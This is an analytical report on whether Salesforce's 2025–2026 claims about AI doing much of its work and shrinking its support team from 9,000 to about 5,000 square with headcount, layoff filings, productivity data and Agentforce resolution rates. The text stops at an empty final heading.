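# Salesforce's claims about AI replacing work and its 2025 support job cuts

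## Salesforce, its AI agents and how job cuts are counted

Salesforce is an American software company based in San Francisco. It sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, mostly by subscription, which businesses use to keep customer records and run their sales, marketing and customer service. It also owns Slack, a workplace messaging app, and since November 2025 has owned Informatica, which makes data management software. Marc Benioff co-founded Salesforce in 1999 and is its chair and chief executive. In 2025 Benioff said that AI did 30 to 50 percent of the company's work, and that AI agents had let it cut support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. Salesforce later denied having laid off 4,000 people. Whether these statements conflict depends on what the agents do and on what Benioff and the company each mean by a job cut.

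### How a support agent handles a question

An AI agent is software built on a language model that carries out multi-step tasks, such as answering a support request, with little human direction. Agentforce is Salesforce's product for building and running them. Salesforce's *Schedules of Selected Environmental and Employee Metrics* defines it as a layer of the company's platform for agents that "respond to inputs, make decisions and take action autonomously". Agentforce went on general release on 24 October 2024.

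When a customer types a question into the Salesforce Help site, the agent first searches for relevant material. According to Salesforce's *Form 10-K*, its annual report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, that material comes from Data 360, a system that makes documents, emails, past conversations and account records searchable. Permissions limit what each agent can see. The software then adds the passages it has found to the language model's prompt, next to the question. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, lets the model draft an answer from those passages instead of relying only on its training.

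When a request needs more than an explanation, the agent can call another program, for example to look up an order or change a record. Fixed rules constrain this step. Many Salesforce customers had already written their policies and workflows as deterministic automation, software in which the same event always triggers the same action, and an agent can start one of those workflows instead of working out the steps itself. If the agent can't finish, the system routes the case to a human support worker and can write a summary for them.

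Not every conversation that an agent completes saves a support engineer work. Some customers would previously have found the right help article by searching and never opened a case. They now get the same content from the agent, which adds to the company's count of AI conversations. Customers who get a poor answer may also open a case later. In its annual report, Salesforce described the benefit modestly, saying that Agentforce makes answers easier to find and that automating "simple and repetitive tasks" frees support engineers for more valuable work. The passage on customer support does not mention a smaller team.

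### Customer zero

In promoting Agentforce, Salesforce calls itself "customer zero", meaning the first large user of its own product. On the earnings call for the last quarter of fiscal 2025, which ended on 31 January 2025, a company speaker said that many vendors talk about agents but "few are able to show that they've got this really running at scale". In AlphaStreet's transcript, the next sentence mentions the "amazing results" of Salesforce as customer zero.

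The support figures appear in the same setting. In its results for that quarter Salesforce (2025) reported that Agentforce had handled 380,000 conversations on the Help site, resolving 84 percent of them and passing 2 percent to a person. Those numbers sat in a list of highlights with the 5,000 Agentforce deals that the company had closed since October. (The two percentages leave about 14 percent of conversations unexplained. Some of those customers may simply have given up.)

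A year later the number of deals had reached 29,000. In its annual report for fiscal 2026, Salesforce names Amazon, Ford, AT&T and GM as customers and says an agent at Southwest Airlines resolves 20 percent of the airline's 20 million yearly requests, which would be about 4 million. In June 2026 Salesforce agreed to pay about $3.6 billion for Fin, formerly Intercom, whose main product is an AI agent for customer support (Salesforce, 2026).

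Agentforce still brings in little money by Salesforce's standards. In its fiscal 2026 results, Salesforce reported $800 million in annual recurring revenue for the product, equal to about 2 percent of the company's $41.5 billion in revenue that year. Agentforce matters to investors mostly for its potential. Goldman (2024), in *Salesforce’s ‘hard pivot’ to AI agents pays off*, counted 80 mentions of Agentforce on a single earnings call. The shares then rose 11 percent to a record, even though Benioff conceded on the call that the product was not yet a "material contributor" to a key measure of contracted future revenue. He also confirmed plans to hire 1,000 to 2,000 more salespeople to sell Agentforce.

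Salesforce's figures may still be accurate. The company uses its agents to handle real customers' problems, and it has better data on the results than almost any outsider. But it chooses which figures to publish, and a smaller support team is much better advertising if the reduction came from AI than if it came from ordinary cost-cutting. The other pressures on its payroll are therefore relevant to explaining the job cuts.

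### Cost-cutting before Agentforce

Salesforce was cutting jobs well before it could attribute the cuts to AI agents. In January 2023 it said it would lay off 10 percent of its staff, about 8,000 people. Robison (2023), in *1,900 employees disappear from Salesforce’s all-employee Slack channel*, reported that two activist investors, Elliott Management and Starboard Value, were pressing for major savings at the time. (Activist investors buy shares in a company and then push its managers to change course.) Since their campaign began, Salesforce had announced plans to cut costs by $3 billion to $5 billion, partly by giving up offices and ending a monthly Friday off. Mason Morfit, the head of a third investment firm, ValueAct Capital, joined the board on 1 March 2023, according to Salesforce's 2023 proxy statement to shareholders.

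The savings quickly showed up in operating profit. Salesforce (2023) reported an operating profit of 3.3 percent of revenue under standard accounting rules in fiscal 2023. A year later it was about 14 percent, based on figures in Salesforce's *FY24 Annual Report*, even after a $988 million restructuring charge.

Meanwhile, revenue growth slowed from 18 percent in fiscal 2023 to 11 percent in fiscal 2024 and about 9 percent in fiscal 2025. Reported growth for fiscal 2026 was 10 percent, or about 8.5 percent without the $399 million from Informatica. Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026) reports growth of 13 percent in the most recent quarter, the three months to October 2026, with $470 million of revenue coming from Informatica. Without that revenue, growth was roughly 8 percent.

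A company in this position has reasons to hold down its payroll whether or not its software can answer support questions. Salesforce also kept restructuring after the 2023 layoffs, booking another $461 million in restructuring charges in fiscal 2025 and $586 million in fiscal 2026. Those charges don't establish why Salesforce cut any particular support job, but they do mean that AI was never the only possible cause.

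### Total headcount, with and without Informatica

The company's total headcount has still grown since 2024. The 2024 and 2026 figures below come from Salesforce's annual reports, and the other two come from Stocknear's *Salesforce Inc. (CRM)* (2025), a financial data page.

| At 31 January | Employees | Change over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 79,390 | +5,849 (+8.0%) |
| 2024 | 72,682 | −6,708 (−8.4%) |
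| 2025 | 76,453 | +3,771 (+5.2%) |
| 2026 | 83,334 | +6,881 (+9.0%) |

The 2023 headcount still included the 8,000 people the company was about to lay off. Headcount fell by only 6,708 over the following year. If all 8,000 left within that year, the company must have hired about 1,300 more people than it lost through other departures. A change in headcount is a net figure, so it doesn't show how many people joined or left.

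The jump in the last row owes most of its size to an acquisition. The notes attached to Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report* on the company's employee data explain that Salesforce counts full-time and part-time employees, and that it adds the staff of an acquired company on the day of the purchase. All of Informatica's employees are therefore in the 2026 data. Informatica had 5,200 employees at the end of 2024, according to Stock Analysis' *Informatica Inc. (INFA)* (2025), another data page. Subtracting them gives:

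83,334 − 5,200 = 78,134

That is 1,681 more than a year earlier, or growth of about 2.2 percent instead of 9.0 percent.

This is a rough estimate. The Informatica figure was almost eleven months old when the deal closed, and if the firm had shrunk to 5,000 people by then, the estimate would be about 2.5 percent. A larger uncertainty would lower the estimate, because the total also includes staff from other companies Salesforce bought in fiscal 2026. If those companies added 1,700 people in total, Salesforce did not grow apart from its acquisitions. I would not rely on anything more precise than "flat or slightly up".

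Total headcount doesn't show what happened to support jobs. A loss of 4,000 support roles would equal about 5 percent of the January 2025 workforce, and new salespeople, engineers and acquired staff could easily offset it.

### Four ways for a team to shrink

The most familiar way to shrink a team is a layoff, in which the employer ends people's jobs. A team can also shrink through attrition, when people resign or retire and the employer doesn't backfill their jobs (hire replacements). A team of 1,000 that loses 12 percent of its members each year this way has 880 left after one year and about 774 after two, without any dismissals. Layoffs and attrition both reduce the company's total headcount as well as the team's.

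Redeployment reduces the team's headcount but not the company's. An employee whose role is being cut moves to another part of the company, so support shrinks while another team, perhaps sales, grows. Salesforce treats this as policy, and its annual report lists "redeploy" as one of the "4R's" of its staff strategy, along with redesign, reskill and rebalance. The company can then truthfully say both that it cut a certain number of support roles and that nobody lost a job.

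Contractors are harder to trace. They work for the company but are usually on another firm's payroll, and the definition of headcount in the Ernst & Young document covers employees but doesn't mention contractors. If Salesforce ended a contract with an outside support firm, people would lose work but the reported headcount would not change. A company can also cut its own employees and send the same work to a contractor, so headcount falls although the work still needs people. Anyone comparing two figures for the size of a support team therefore needs to know whether both include contractors.

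### What a WARN notice records

The public record of layoffs in the United States comes largely from WARN notices, which are required by the federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act of 1988. Employers with at least 100 full-time workers must give workers and state officials 60 days' warning before a plant closing or mass layoff. A closing counts if at least 50 people lose their jobs at a single site. A mass layoff counts if it affects at least 500 people at a single site, or 50 to 499 if they make up at least a third of the staff there.

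Some states set a lower threshold. California's law applies to 50 layoffs at one site within 30 days, regardless of the share of the workforce. *Salesforce cuts 133 more jobs in its third 2026 round* (Stan, 2026) reported layoff filings in August 2026 for 74 jobs in San Francisco and 59 in Washington state. At a headquarters with thousands of employees, 74 jobs is far less than a third of the workforce, so the federal rule alone would probably not have required a notice for San Francisco.

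Stan also pointed out that the filings did not cite AI. That is weak evidence about why the jobs were cut, since the federal rules don't require an employer to give a reason.

A WARN notice covers only layoffs that are large enough and close enough together. It leaves out people who move to another job in the company, as well as resignations and retirements, so jobs cut by not replacing people who leave never appear. When a company drops contractors, any duty to give notice falls on the firm that employs them. Small cuts across many offices can also stay below the thresholds. But a notice can overstate layoffs, because it gives the number the employer expects, and some of those people may find another role inside the company before their last day. On balance, the sum of a company's notices is best read as a rough minimum for its US layoffs.

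For Salesforce, the largest omission is probably workplaces outside the United States, which the law does not cover. They employed 49 percent of the company's staff in January 2024, according to its annual report for that year. The 2023 layoffs reached well beyond American offices, and Robison described staff meetings about the cuts in Germany, Ireland and the United Kingdom. The company did not tell employees how many people it had laid off in that round, so one employee tracked the membership of the company-wide Slack channel, which fell from about 82,500 to 80,600 in a day.

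Other countries have their own rules on redundancies, but that paperwork doesn't go into American state records, so WARN notices would not show job cuts in India. Outsiders sometimes have little else to go on. Free Press Journal's *Salesforce Layoffs Reach India* relies on anonymous posts on Blind, a forum for employees, that discussed severance packages of up to 21 weeks. Such posts are poor evidence of how many jobs were cut.

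## The claims that AI does 30 to 50 percent of the work and that no engineers need hiring

In an interview for Bloomberg's programme *The Circuit*, which Bloomberg reported on 26 June 2025, Benioff told Emily Chang that AI was already doing "30% to 50% of the work" at his company. According to Bloomberg Law's *Salesforce CEO Says 30% of Internal Work Is Handled by AI* (2025), which quotes the remark, he pointed to functions that included software engineering and customer service. It is harder to tell what he was counting than it is with a WARN notice.

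The Stack's fuller account of the interview lists the functions as engineering, coding, support and service. Benioff expected AI's share of the work to keep growing, and said that people could now "move on to do higher value work". He put the accuracy of the company's AI at about 93 percent.

Neither account gives a method for either number. The accuracy figure means little unless readers know which tasks it covers and who decides that an answer is wrong. The term "work" is even vaguer. Benioff said he had written the company's annual business plan with another executive and an AI "partner", but he didn't explain how much of that plan would count as AI's work. *The new CEO flex* (Goldman, 2025) reports that spokespeople for Salesforce, Microsoft and Google all declined to explain how their companies had calculated such figures.

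### A share of the work or a gain in productivity

In a later Bloomberg interview, Benioff used the same numbers to describe productivity. "We're looking at productivity levels of 30 to 50% this year," he said of "key functions like engineering, coding and support", as quoted in Benzinga's *Marc Benioff Says AI Now Handles Up To 50% Of Work*. He presumably meant that each worker in those functions was producing 30 to 50 percent more. That is a smaller claim than AI doing 30 to 50 percent of the work, and it doesn't cover most of the company.

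Suppose 100 engineers complete 100 units of work a month. If each becomes 30 percent more productive, the company can get the same 100 units from about 77 engineers (100 ÷ 1.3), or 23 percent fewer. If instead AI does half of all the work and the 100 engineers still do as much as before, their 100 units are half of the total, so output has doubled to 200.

| Claim | Output if staff numbers hold | Staff needed for the old output |
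|---|---|---|
| Productivity is up 30% | +30% | −23% |
| Productivity is up 50% | +50% | −33% |
| AI does 30% of the work | +43% | −30% |
| AI does 50% of the work | +100% | −50% |

The last two rows rest on the assumption that employees would otherwise have done the AI's share of the work themselves, which is often untrue. If a company has AI summarise every meeting, the AI's share of the work rises, but this saves time only if someone used to write those summaries.

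Reporters set Benioff's figure beside others from Microsoft and Google, but those cover only code. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said that AI wrote 20 to 30 percent of the company's code, and Sundar Pichai of Google said over 30 percent. Code can at least be counted, although Goldman points out that Google's figure could refer to lines the AI suggested or to lines that went into finished products.

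Pichai also estimated that AI had made Google's engineers about 10 percent more productive, based on the hours they saved each week. A 30 percent share of code would imply a gain of 43 percent, as in the table, only if writing code were an engineer's whole job. Engineers also design systems, review each other's work and go to meetings. Someone who spends a third of the week writing code, and has AI write 30 percent of it, saves about a tenth of the week, minus the time spent checking the result.

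Salesforce has since published company-wide estimates. On the May 2026 earnings call, the finance chief, Robin Washington, said that Slackbot, an AI assistant inside Slack, was producing annual productivity gains of 3.8 million hours for employees. Across 83,000 people, that is about 46 hours each, or 2.4 percent of a 1,900-hour working year. Miguel Milano, then chief revenue officer, put the gain for the whole company at around 3 percent. By August, the figure for Slackbot was 8.1 million hours (Salesforce, 2026), which is about 5 percent of working time.

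Slackbot is only one tool, and engineers and support workers have others that probably save them far more. But Washington called it the company's fastest-adopted AI tool, and its 5 percent in August 2026 seems low next to the June 2025 claim that AI was doing 30 to 50 percent of all work. That claim is much easier to believe if it covers only engineering and support.

### What revenue can and cannot test

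If AI had taken over half of Salesforce's work during fiscal 2026 and employees had kept doing as much as before, output per employee would have doubled. Excluding Informatica, revenue grew by about 8.5 percent and the workforce by perhaps 2 percent, so revenue per employee rose by roughly 6 percent. Salesforce doesn't expect a sudden jump in revenue either. Xinhua reports that the company forecasts $46.25 billion to $46.4 billion for fiscal 2027, up 11 to 12 percent, including a full twelve months of Informatica.

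Revenue is a weak test, though, because subscription revenue in any year depends heavily on contracts signed earlier. According to TechBriefly (2026), Salesforce had more than $72 billion in contracted but unrecognised revenue in February 2026. That is about 21 months of revenue at the fiscal 2026 rate. Customers also don't pay twice as much when engineers ship twice as many features, and answering support questions faster brings in almost no revenue directly. Benioff didn't give a starting point either, so part of AI's share of the work could have built up before fiscal 2026 began.

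Savings on labour should show up more clearly in profit margins. Salesforce's operating margin was 22.8 percent in the quarter to October 2026, up from 21.3 percent a year earlier. The rise is consistent with AI saving money, but layoffs or higher prices would also raise the margin, and savings that a company spends on hiring elsewhere may not show up in it.

### From "no new engineers" to a flat headcount

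Benioff had been making a more specific claim about engineers since December 2024, when he said on the podcast *20VC with Harry Stebbings*, "We're not adding any more software engineers next year". His reason was that Agentforce and other AI tools had raised engineering productivity by more than 30 percent. *Salesforce Will Hire No More Software Engineers in 2025, Says Marc Benioff* (Martin, 2024) reports that he also expected to have fewer support engineers and more salespeople, and thought the company would "probably be larger" in five years.

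A few weeks later he sounded less certain. He told another podcast, *The Logan Bartlett Show*, that Salesforce was "seriously debating" whether to hire anyone in engineering that year, according to ITPro's *‘Maybe we aren't going to hire anybody this year’*. On the February 2025 earnings call he was firm again. "We're not going to hire any new engineers this year," he said, according to TechRadar's *Salesforce CEO says no plans to hire more engineers*, and he again cited a 30 percent productivity increase.

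These statements mix up two policies. A company that isn't "adding" engineers can still replace those who leave, which keeps the total steady, while at a company that hires no new engineers the total falls whenever one leaves.

Benioff's later remarks fit the milder policy. In January 2026 he told the talk show TBPN that he had held engineering headcount "mostly flat this year", at "about 15,000", according to ITPro's *‘They’re more productive than ever’*. On the May 2026 earnings call he said the number had been mostly flat for about two years. Burleigh (2026), in *As AI slashes white-collar jobs*, called this a recruitment freeze, but a true freeze would have noticeably reduced the number of engineers. If 8 percent of 15,000 engineers leave each year (an illustrative rate, since Salesforce doesn't publish one for engineers), the company has to hire 1,200 a year to keep headcount flat. With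 no hiring, it would have about 12,700 after two years.

There is also direct evidence of hiring. In May 2026, Salesforce's engineering blog was inviting readers to apply for jobs, and Stan (2026) reported in August that the company had hired senior engineers away from Microsoft. So "no new engineers" most likely meant no net growth in the number of engineers.

Even "flat" is approximate, because Benioff rounds to the nearest thousand or so, which could hide a change of several hundred. The purchase of Informatica must also have brought in some engineers. If the 15,000 in May 2026 included them, the rest of the engineering staff had shrunk.

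### The coding evidence from 2026

Salesforce gave much more detail about its engineering in 2026 than it had when Benioff first announced the pause. In May its engineering chief, Srinivas Tallapragada, wrote on the Salesforce website that the company had given all its engineers Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and removed the limits on how much they could use it.

His main example was moving 33 API endpoints, which programs use to exchange data, to a new cloud system. The team estimated that the traditional method would take seven person-days per endpoint, or 231 in all. With Claude, the work took 13 days. Engineers wrote a set of rules and model solutions for Claude to follow. Claude then repeatedly built, tested and corrected the code without human intervention, working on several endpoints in parallel. When reviewers found a problem, the team added the lesson to the rules.

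Tallapragada called this 18 times faster, which is 231 divided by 13. But the 231 are person-days, and the 13 appear to be calendar days. The comparison holds if one engineer did the work. If five engineers worked on it for all 13 days, it took 65 person-days, and the saving was a factor of about 3.6. The post doesn't include the size of the team.

The 231 figure is also an estimate of work that nobody did. Tech Times' *Salesforce Will Not Hire More Software Engineers Next Year* (2026) explains that migrations suit coding agents unusually well because they involve many similar pieces of code, a known target and automatic tests. Salesforce also picked this case to publish, so it shows that agents can now save a great deal of labour on a suitable project, which is a real achievement, but not how much they save on an average one.

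The figures for the whole engineering organisation are better evidence. They compare output per developer with the same month a year earlier.

| Measure | April 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Work items completed | +50.8% | +90.5% |
| Pull requests merged | +79% | +88.1% |
| "Effective Output" score | +151.3% | +200.3% |

A pull request is a batch of code changes that an engineer submits for review. Effective Output is a score that Salesforce developed with Stanford University. According to a September post on the Salesforce website, a machine learning model rates the quality, complexity and effort of each code change as a panel of senior engineers would.

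For April, these measures imply that the company could have matched the previous year's output with anywhere from 40 to 66 percent of its engineers. Salesforce argues in another post on engineering productivity that traditional metrics miss the true impact of AI. That may be right, but it leaves outsiders dependent on a score they can't check. Counts of work items and pull requests also become less reliable once managers push for higher numbers, since an engineer can split one task into two. In 2026, Salesforce challenged every engineering team to achieve "exponential productivity" in 90 days.

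Quality seems to have held up. Tallapragada reported that customer-facing incidents per pull request fell by 47.1 percent. Each developer merged 79 percent more pull requests, so incidents per developer fell by only about 5 percent (1.79 × 0.529 = 0.95), and customers saw roughly as many incidents as before.

None of these figures includes a deduction for the cost of the AI. That cost must be considerable, since Salesforce said that setting cheaper models as the default saved $864,000 in the first week. The company also has a financial interest in the tool's reputation. Its stake in Anthropic accounted for most of a $2.61 billion investment gain in the quarter to July 2026, according to Constellation Research's *Salesforce Q2 shines amid AI demand* (2026). In August, the two companies announced a joint product called Claudeforce.

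The larger problem is that Salesforce ran its 30-day pilot of agentic coding, with just over 200 engineers, in March 2026, fifteen months after Benioff announced the hiring pause. The new figures could justify keeping engineering headcount flat now, but they are not evidence for the 30 percent gain he cited in 2024. Salesforce has published nothing comparable for that gain.

### Cost control and the growth in sales

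The pause also looks a lot like earlier ones that had nothing to do with AI. Salesforce froze hiring from October 2022 to January 2023, just before that year's large layoffs. In January 2024 Ross Harmes, a chief of staff at Slack, told colleagues in a memo that the company was pausing all hiring in its technology and product divisions. Robison (2024), in *Salesforce and Slack ‘pause all hiring’ in tech and product divisions*, reported that the pause would last at least a quarter and that its end would depend on "how the numbers are looking". The 2024 pause came a few months after Salesforce set out to hire 3,300 people.

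Harmes did not give AI as a reason. He assured managers that "we won't ask you to do the same amount of work with fewer people", whereas a productivity argument would claim that fewer people could do the same work. Salesforce accepted that the memo was real but disputed its description of the policy, saying that the company was "not freezing hiring in any departments" and would continue "strategic hiring".

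Benioff's dates support the cost-control reading. If engineering headcount had been flat for about two years by May 2026, the flat period began around May 2024, about five months before Agentforce went on sale. Fortune (2024) reported that Brian Millham, then chief operating officer, told investors in June 2024 that the company would make "reshaping decisions" if it wasn't getting the most from everybody. On the May 2026 call, Benioff described not hiring more engineers as "a key part of our margin story" and said Salesforce was not hiring more general and administrative staff either.

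Cost control and AI probably both explain why Salesforce stopped adding engineers. Managers who wanted to hold down the payroll had a reason to stop hiring regardless of AI, and better coding tools made it easier to manage without new engineers. By 2026 the tools may well have been the main reason the company could keep the pause going. The case for AI is much weaker for 2024, and cost control seems the better explanation of why the pause began.

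Salesforce kept hiring salespeople. In February 2025 it was cutting more than 1,000 roles while hiring people to sell AI products, according to *Salesforce cutting 1,000 roles while hiring salespeople for AI* (Ford, 2025). Benioff had already planned to hire another 1,000 to 2,000 salespeople. In January 2026 he said that "we hired 20% more account executives" that year, and in August he put their number at 15,000, about the same as the number of engineers.

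If he meant that the sales team had grown by 20 percent to about 15,000, it had gained about 2,500 people. Excluding Informatica, the whole company grew by at most about 1,700 in fiscal 2026. The dates don't match exactly, but the figures suggest that headcount outside sales fell.

Benioff's explanation was that agents can qualify leads and provide service but can't yet sell. Customers also needed persuading to adopt Agentforce. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told The Stack in 2025 that adoption had "not met expectations", citing missing features and inconsistent results. One would expect a company with a new product to shift towards sales, whatever effect AI had on its engineers' work.

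### Layoffs in 2026

Salesforce also laid people off in at least four rounds in 2026. In early February it cut fewer than 1,000 jobs across marketing, product and data, according to *Salesforce Reportedly Trims Workforce, Appoints New Leaders Amid AI Pivot* (Mathew, 2026), which relied on reporting by Business Insider. Salesforce Ben, a news site for people who work with Salesforce software, listed the Agentforce team among those affected.

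In May the company lowered its forecast for operating margin under standard accounting rules, largely because of higher restructuring costs. The next round of layoffs followed in June. A California notice covered 86 positions in sales, administration, and technology and product, and Quartz (2026) reported further cuts in Washington state and abroad. Quartz listed the Agentforce team among those affected, while Outlook Business' *Salesforce Lays Off 86 Employees across MuleSoft, Marketing Cloud* reported that the cuts affected people working on Agentforce but did not directly affect its core team.

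August's round of 133 job cuts bears most directly on the claim about engineers. The 59 jobs cut in Washington leaned heavily towards engineering and included software engineers, technical support engineers and a senior vice president of software engineering. Stan doesn't break down the other 74, in San Francisco, so the whole round can't be described as mostly engineers. The Washington notice ruled out relocation and contracting out as causes, but neither state's filing mentions AI. Salesforce didn't explain whether the cuts came from automation or ordinary restructuring. Tallapragada, who had written the May post about coding agents, was leaving the company at about the same time.

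The number of engineers at Salesforce could have stayed flat despite the engineering layoffs if the company was hiring other engineers, perhaps with different skills. But the layoffs are harder to reconcile with the idea that AI merely let the company avoid adding people.

The latest round came in November, and Salesforce has not disclosed its size (International Business Times UK, *Salesforce Lays Off Manager*, 2026). It included a senior manager of IT compliance who had worked there for almost 12 years. Kanchwala's report on her case, *'To Say I'm Gutted Is An Understatement'*, dates an earlier cut of 86 Californian employees to 7 August. That was the last day on the payroll for the people in the June notice, so a total for the year should count them only once.

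## The fall in support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000

Benioff made his most specific claim about AI and jobs on *The Logan Bartlett Show*, in an episode released on 29 August 2025. He said he had reduced his customer support team "from 9,000 heads to about 5,000, because I need less heads", a fall of 44 percent. *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps* (Mitchell, 2025) reports the evidence he gave, which was that AI agents and support workers had each handled about 1.5 million customer conversations over the same period, with nearly identical satisfaction scores. Benioff called the change a chance to "rebalance my headcount", which could mean moving people as well as dismissing them.

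Shein (2025), in *Salesforce ‘Needs Less Heads,’ So It Cut 4,000 Jobs*, reports that support costs fell 17 percent from the start of 2025, much less than the 44 percent fall in staff. The two figures are compatible if the 17 percent refers to total spending over the period. If 4,000 people left at an even pace between January and August, the average team was 7,000, or 22 percent below the starting size. But if the 17 percent compares costs in August with costs in January, the people who left cost on average about 38 percent as much as the average support worker (17 ÷ 44.4, treating staff as the only cost). Low-paid workers abroad would fit that description, and contractors might too.

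### The September earnings call

Benioff was much vaguer about the starting figure five days later. In Salesforce's (2025) transcript of the 3 September earnings call, he suggests 6,000, 7,000, 8,000 and 9,000 as the number of people in support, then adds "whatever the number is". He was talking about 26 years of customer service, so he may have had a growing team in mind. But the starting figure matters, because a team that went from 6,000 to 5,000 lost only 1,000 people.

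Mark Murphy, an analyst at JP Morgan, then asked about the cut. He said other software companies had told him they were holding support headcount flat, and none had reported a reduction of "close to 40%". He asked what was holding those companies back, and what Salesforce would gain from turning support roles into sales roles. Benioff did not correct the percentage or explain how the people had left. He attributed the other companies' caution to timing, "nonsense" from rival executives and fear of dramatic change.

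Elsewhere on the call, he said agents had not taken over the support channel because their accuracy was "probably about in the 90s" and people still had to handle the cases that agents passed on. He also said Salesforce removes poor performers every year, which would reduce headcount with or without AI.

### Redeployed, not replaced, or not laid off

Salesforce had begun moving support workers into sales and account management by December 2024, according to Fortune (2024). After the podcast, a spokesperson told Business Insider that Agentforce had reduced the number of support cases and that "we no longer need to actively backfill support engineer roles", Shein reports. The company also said it had redeployed hundreds of employees into professional services, sales and customer success.

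Salesforce would not say how much layoffs and attrition had each contributed to the fall. When asked, spokeswoman Annie Vincent replied only that the company continuously assesses its structure and rebalances as needed, according to the Daily Herald's *Automation comes for tech jobs in the world capital of AI*.

In February 2026 a company spokesperson went further, saying "Salesforce did not lay off 4,000 employees" (Bacudo, 2026, *Salesforce disputes reports it cut 4,000 roles over AI*). The spokesperson attributed the reports to a restructuring of parts of customer support over several months, through redeployment, attrition and decisions not to fill vacated roles. The company also said that it "did not replace 4,000 roles with AI".

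The first denial is compatible with what Benioff said, since a team can shrink by 4,000 without 4,000 layoffs. The second is much harder to reconcile with his account. He said he needed fewer people because agents were handling half the conversations, and the company said in September that Agentforce had made backfilling unnecessary. Leaving a job empty because software now does the work is replacing the role with AI, in the ordinary sense of the words. The second denial is accurate only if "replace" means dismissing someone and handing their job to an agent, or if AI accounted for only some of the 4,000.

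The company's statements also leave it unclear where all the support workers went. The Tech Outlook's *Salesforce Responds to AI Layoff Reports, Says Headcount Was Rebalanced, Not Cut* reports that Salesforce said by email that it had redeployed roles from support into sales without reducing its overall workforce. In an April 2026 article on the programme, Salesforce (2026) again counted only "hundreds" of redeployed support engineers, fewer than the 4,000 that the email seemed to imply. Some found new jobs through an internal job marketplace, and others moved in groups. One former support engineer joined a team in India that persuades customers to renew their contracts.

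A role, however, is a position in a budget, so Salesforce could move one without moving the person who held it. It could close a support position when someone resigned and use the money to hire a salesperson from outside. This reading fits the growth in sales staff and the roughly flat total headcount, and it would make both "hundreds" and "4,000" correct.

### Trying to account for 4,000 people

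WARN notices account for only a small part of the reduction. LayoffTracker's *Salesforce Inc layoffs in 2025*, which compiles state records, lists three notices covering 508 people. One covered 153 people in San Francisco, who left in April. The other two took effect on 3 November and covered 262 people in San Francisco and 93 in Washington state. Even if all 508 had worked in support, they would make up only 13 percent of the 4,000-person reduction.

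Most of the employees in these layoffs probably didn't work in support. Semjonova's *Salesforce Lays Off 350+ Employees Across San Francisco, Washington State, and Ireland* reports that the notice for the 262 lists 161 jobs in technology and product, 97 in general administration and four in sales. She concludes that these layoffs were probably separate from the 4,000. But the company may have listed some support engineers under technology, since Tallapragada was in charge of both engineering and customer success at the time. Salesforce did not tell GeekWire which roles it was cutting in Washington.

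In August, Benioff described a reduction that had already happened, but 355 of the 508 people did not leave until November. Only the 153 from April could have been part of it, and they account for less than 4 percent of the drop of about 4,000.

These notices do not cover every layoff. Semjonova mentions more than 30 job cuts in Ireland, and Fortune (2025) could not determine which divisions lost the more than 1,000 roles that Salesforce was cutting in February 2025. Spread over 508 people, the $586 million restructuring charge for fiscal 2026 would be more than $1.1 million each. The charge covers the whole company and may include costs other than severance, but it suggests that Salesforce paid many more people to leave than the notices list.

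The table below is an attempt to account for a fall of 4,000 staff over one year, since Benioff said the team had numbered 9,000 "a year ago". All the inputs are guesses except the number of redeployed staff, which the company described as "hundreds".

| How people left support | Moderate guess | Generous guess |
|---|---|---|
| Attrition without backfill | 1,080 (12% of 9,000) | 1,800 (20% of 9,000) |
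| Redeployment | 500 | 900 |
| Layoffs by August 2025 | 300 | 1,000 |
| **Total** | **1,880** | **3,700** |
| Still unexplained | 2,120 | 300 |

The generous column assumes that 1,000 of February's job cuts were all in support, which is very unlikely, and it still falls short.

Contractors could explain the gap. Neither Benioff nor Salesforce, in its later statements, specified whether the 9,000 included them. If it did, much of the gap could be outside support workers whose contracts Salesforce let expire, which would also help explain why costs fell so much less than staff numbers. The 9,000 may also have been a rough figure. Both explanations seem more likely than an unnoticed layoff of several thousand employees, but the public figures aren't enough to choose between them.

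### A resolution rate that fell from 85 to 63 percent

Whether the agents could have done the work of 4,000 people depends partly on how many questions they resolved. Salesforce has published a resolution rate many times, and the rate has dropped considerably.

| Published | Conversations to date | Resolution rate |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 380,000 | 84% |
| April 2025 | 500,000 | 84% |
| July 2025 | 1 million | about 85% |
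| September 2025 | 1.4 million | 77% |
| April 2026 | 2.6 million | 63% |
| 2026 | 4 million | 70% |
| August 2026 | 5 million | 63% |

The April 2025 figure comes from Salesforce's *Lessons from 500,000 Agentforce Customer Conversations*, and the July one from a Salesforce post about training its agents. Benioff gave the 77 percent figure on the September call. The 2.6 million conversations in the April 2026 article are from an earlier date, given only as "a few months" after the launch. The last two rows come from a Salesforce post about its Help Agent and from Salesforce's customer zero page, and their figures don't agree.

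If these figures are running averages, the agent's resolution rate fell sharply before partly recovering. For the average to fall from 85 percent at 1 million conversations to 77 percent at 1.4 million, the agent must have resolved only 57 percent of the 400,000 in between. It would have resolved 47 percent of the next 1.2 million, then about 63 percent of the rest to keep the average steady up to 5 million.

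A change in what counts as resolved would explain at least the first drop more simply. In mid-2025 Tableau, a data visualisation company that Salesforce owns, said in the same paragraph that Agentforce was resolving "more than 85%" of requests autonomously and that it had a resolution rate of "nearly 80%" over the first million. Two measures appear to have been in use at once.

The resolution rate for the Japanese service shows a similar drop. Salesforce first reported that the service resolved 86 percent of 12,000 conversations, then reported 77 percent of more than 50,000 in a later version of the same post. In its guide to support metrics, Salesforce says that it adopts better ways to measure performance when it finds them.

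Harder questions may have lowered the rate too. VentureBeat reports that the company first offered the agent to about 10 percent of traffic, and only to logged-in customers who wrote in English. It later opened the agent to more customers and added six languages. But the rate had stayed at about 85 percent while the total grew from 380,000 to a million, so a wider audience is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

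If Salesforce did adopt a stricter definition, the lower figures are probably more accurate. Since July 2026 the company has sold a ready-made version of its help agent at a price per resolution, according to The Agile Brand Guide's *Salesforce Announces Pre-Packaged Agentforce Help Agent with Pay-Per-Resolution Pricing Model*. Its customers therefore now have a financial reason to challenge a generous count of resolutions.

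### Why half the conversations is not half the labour

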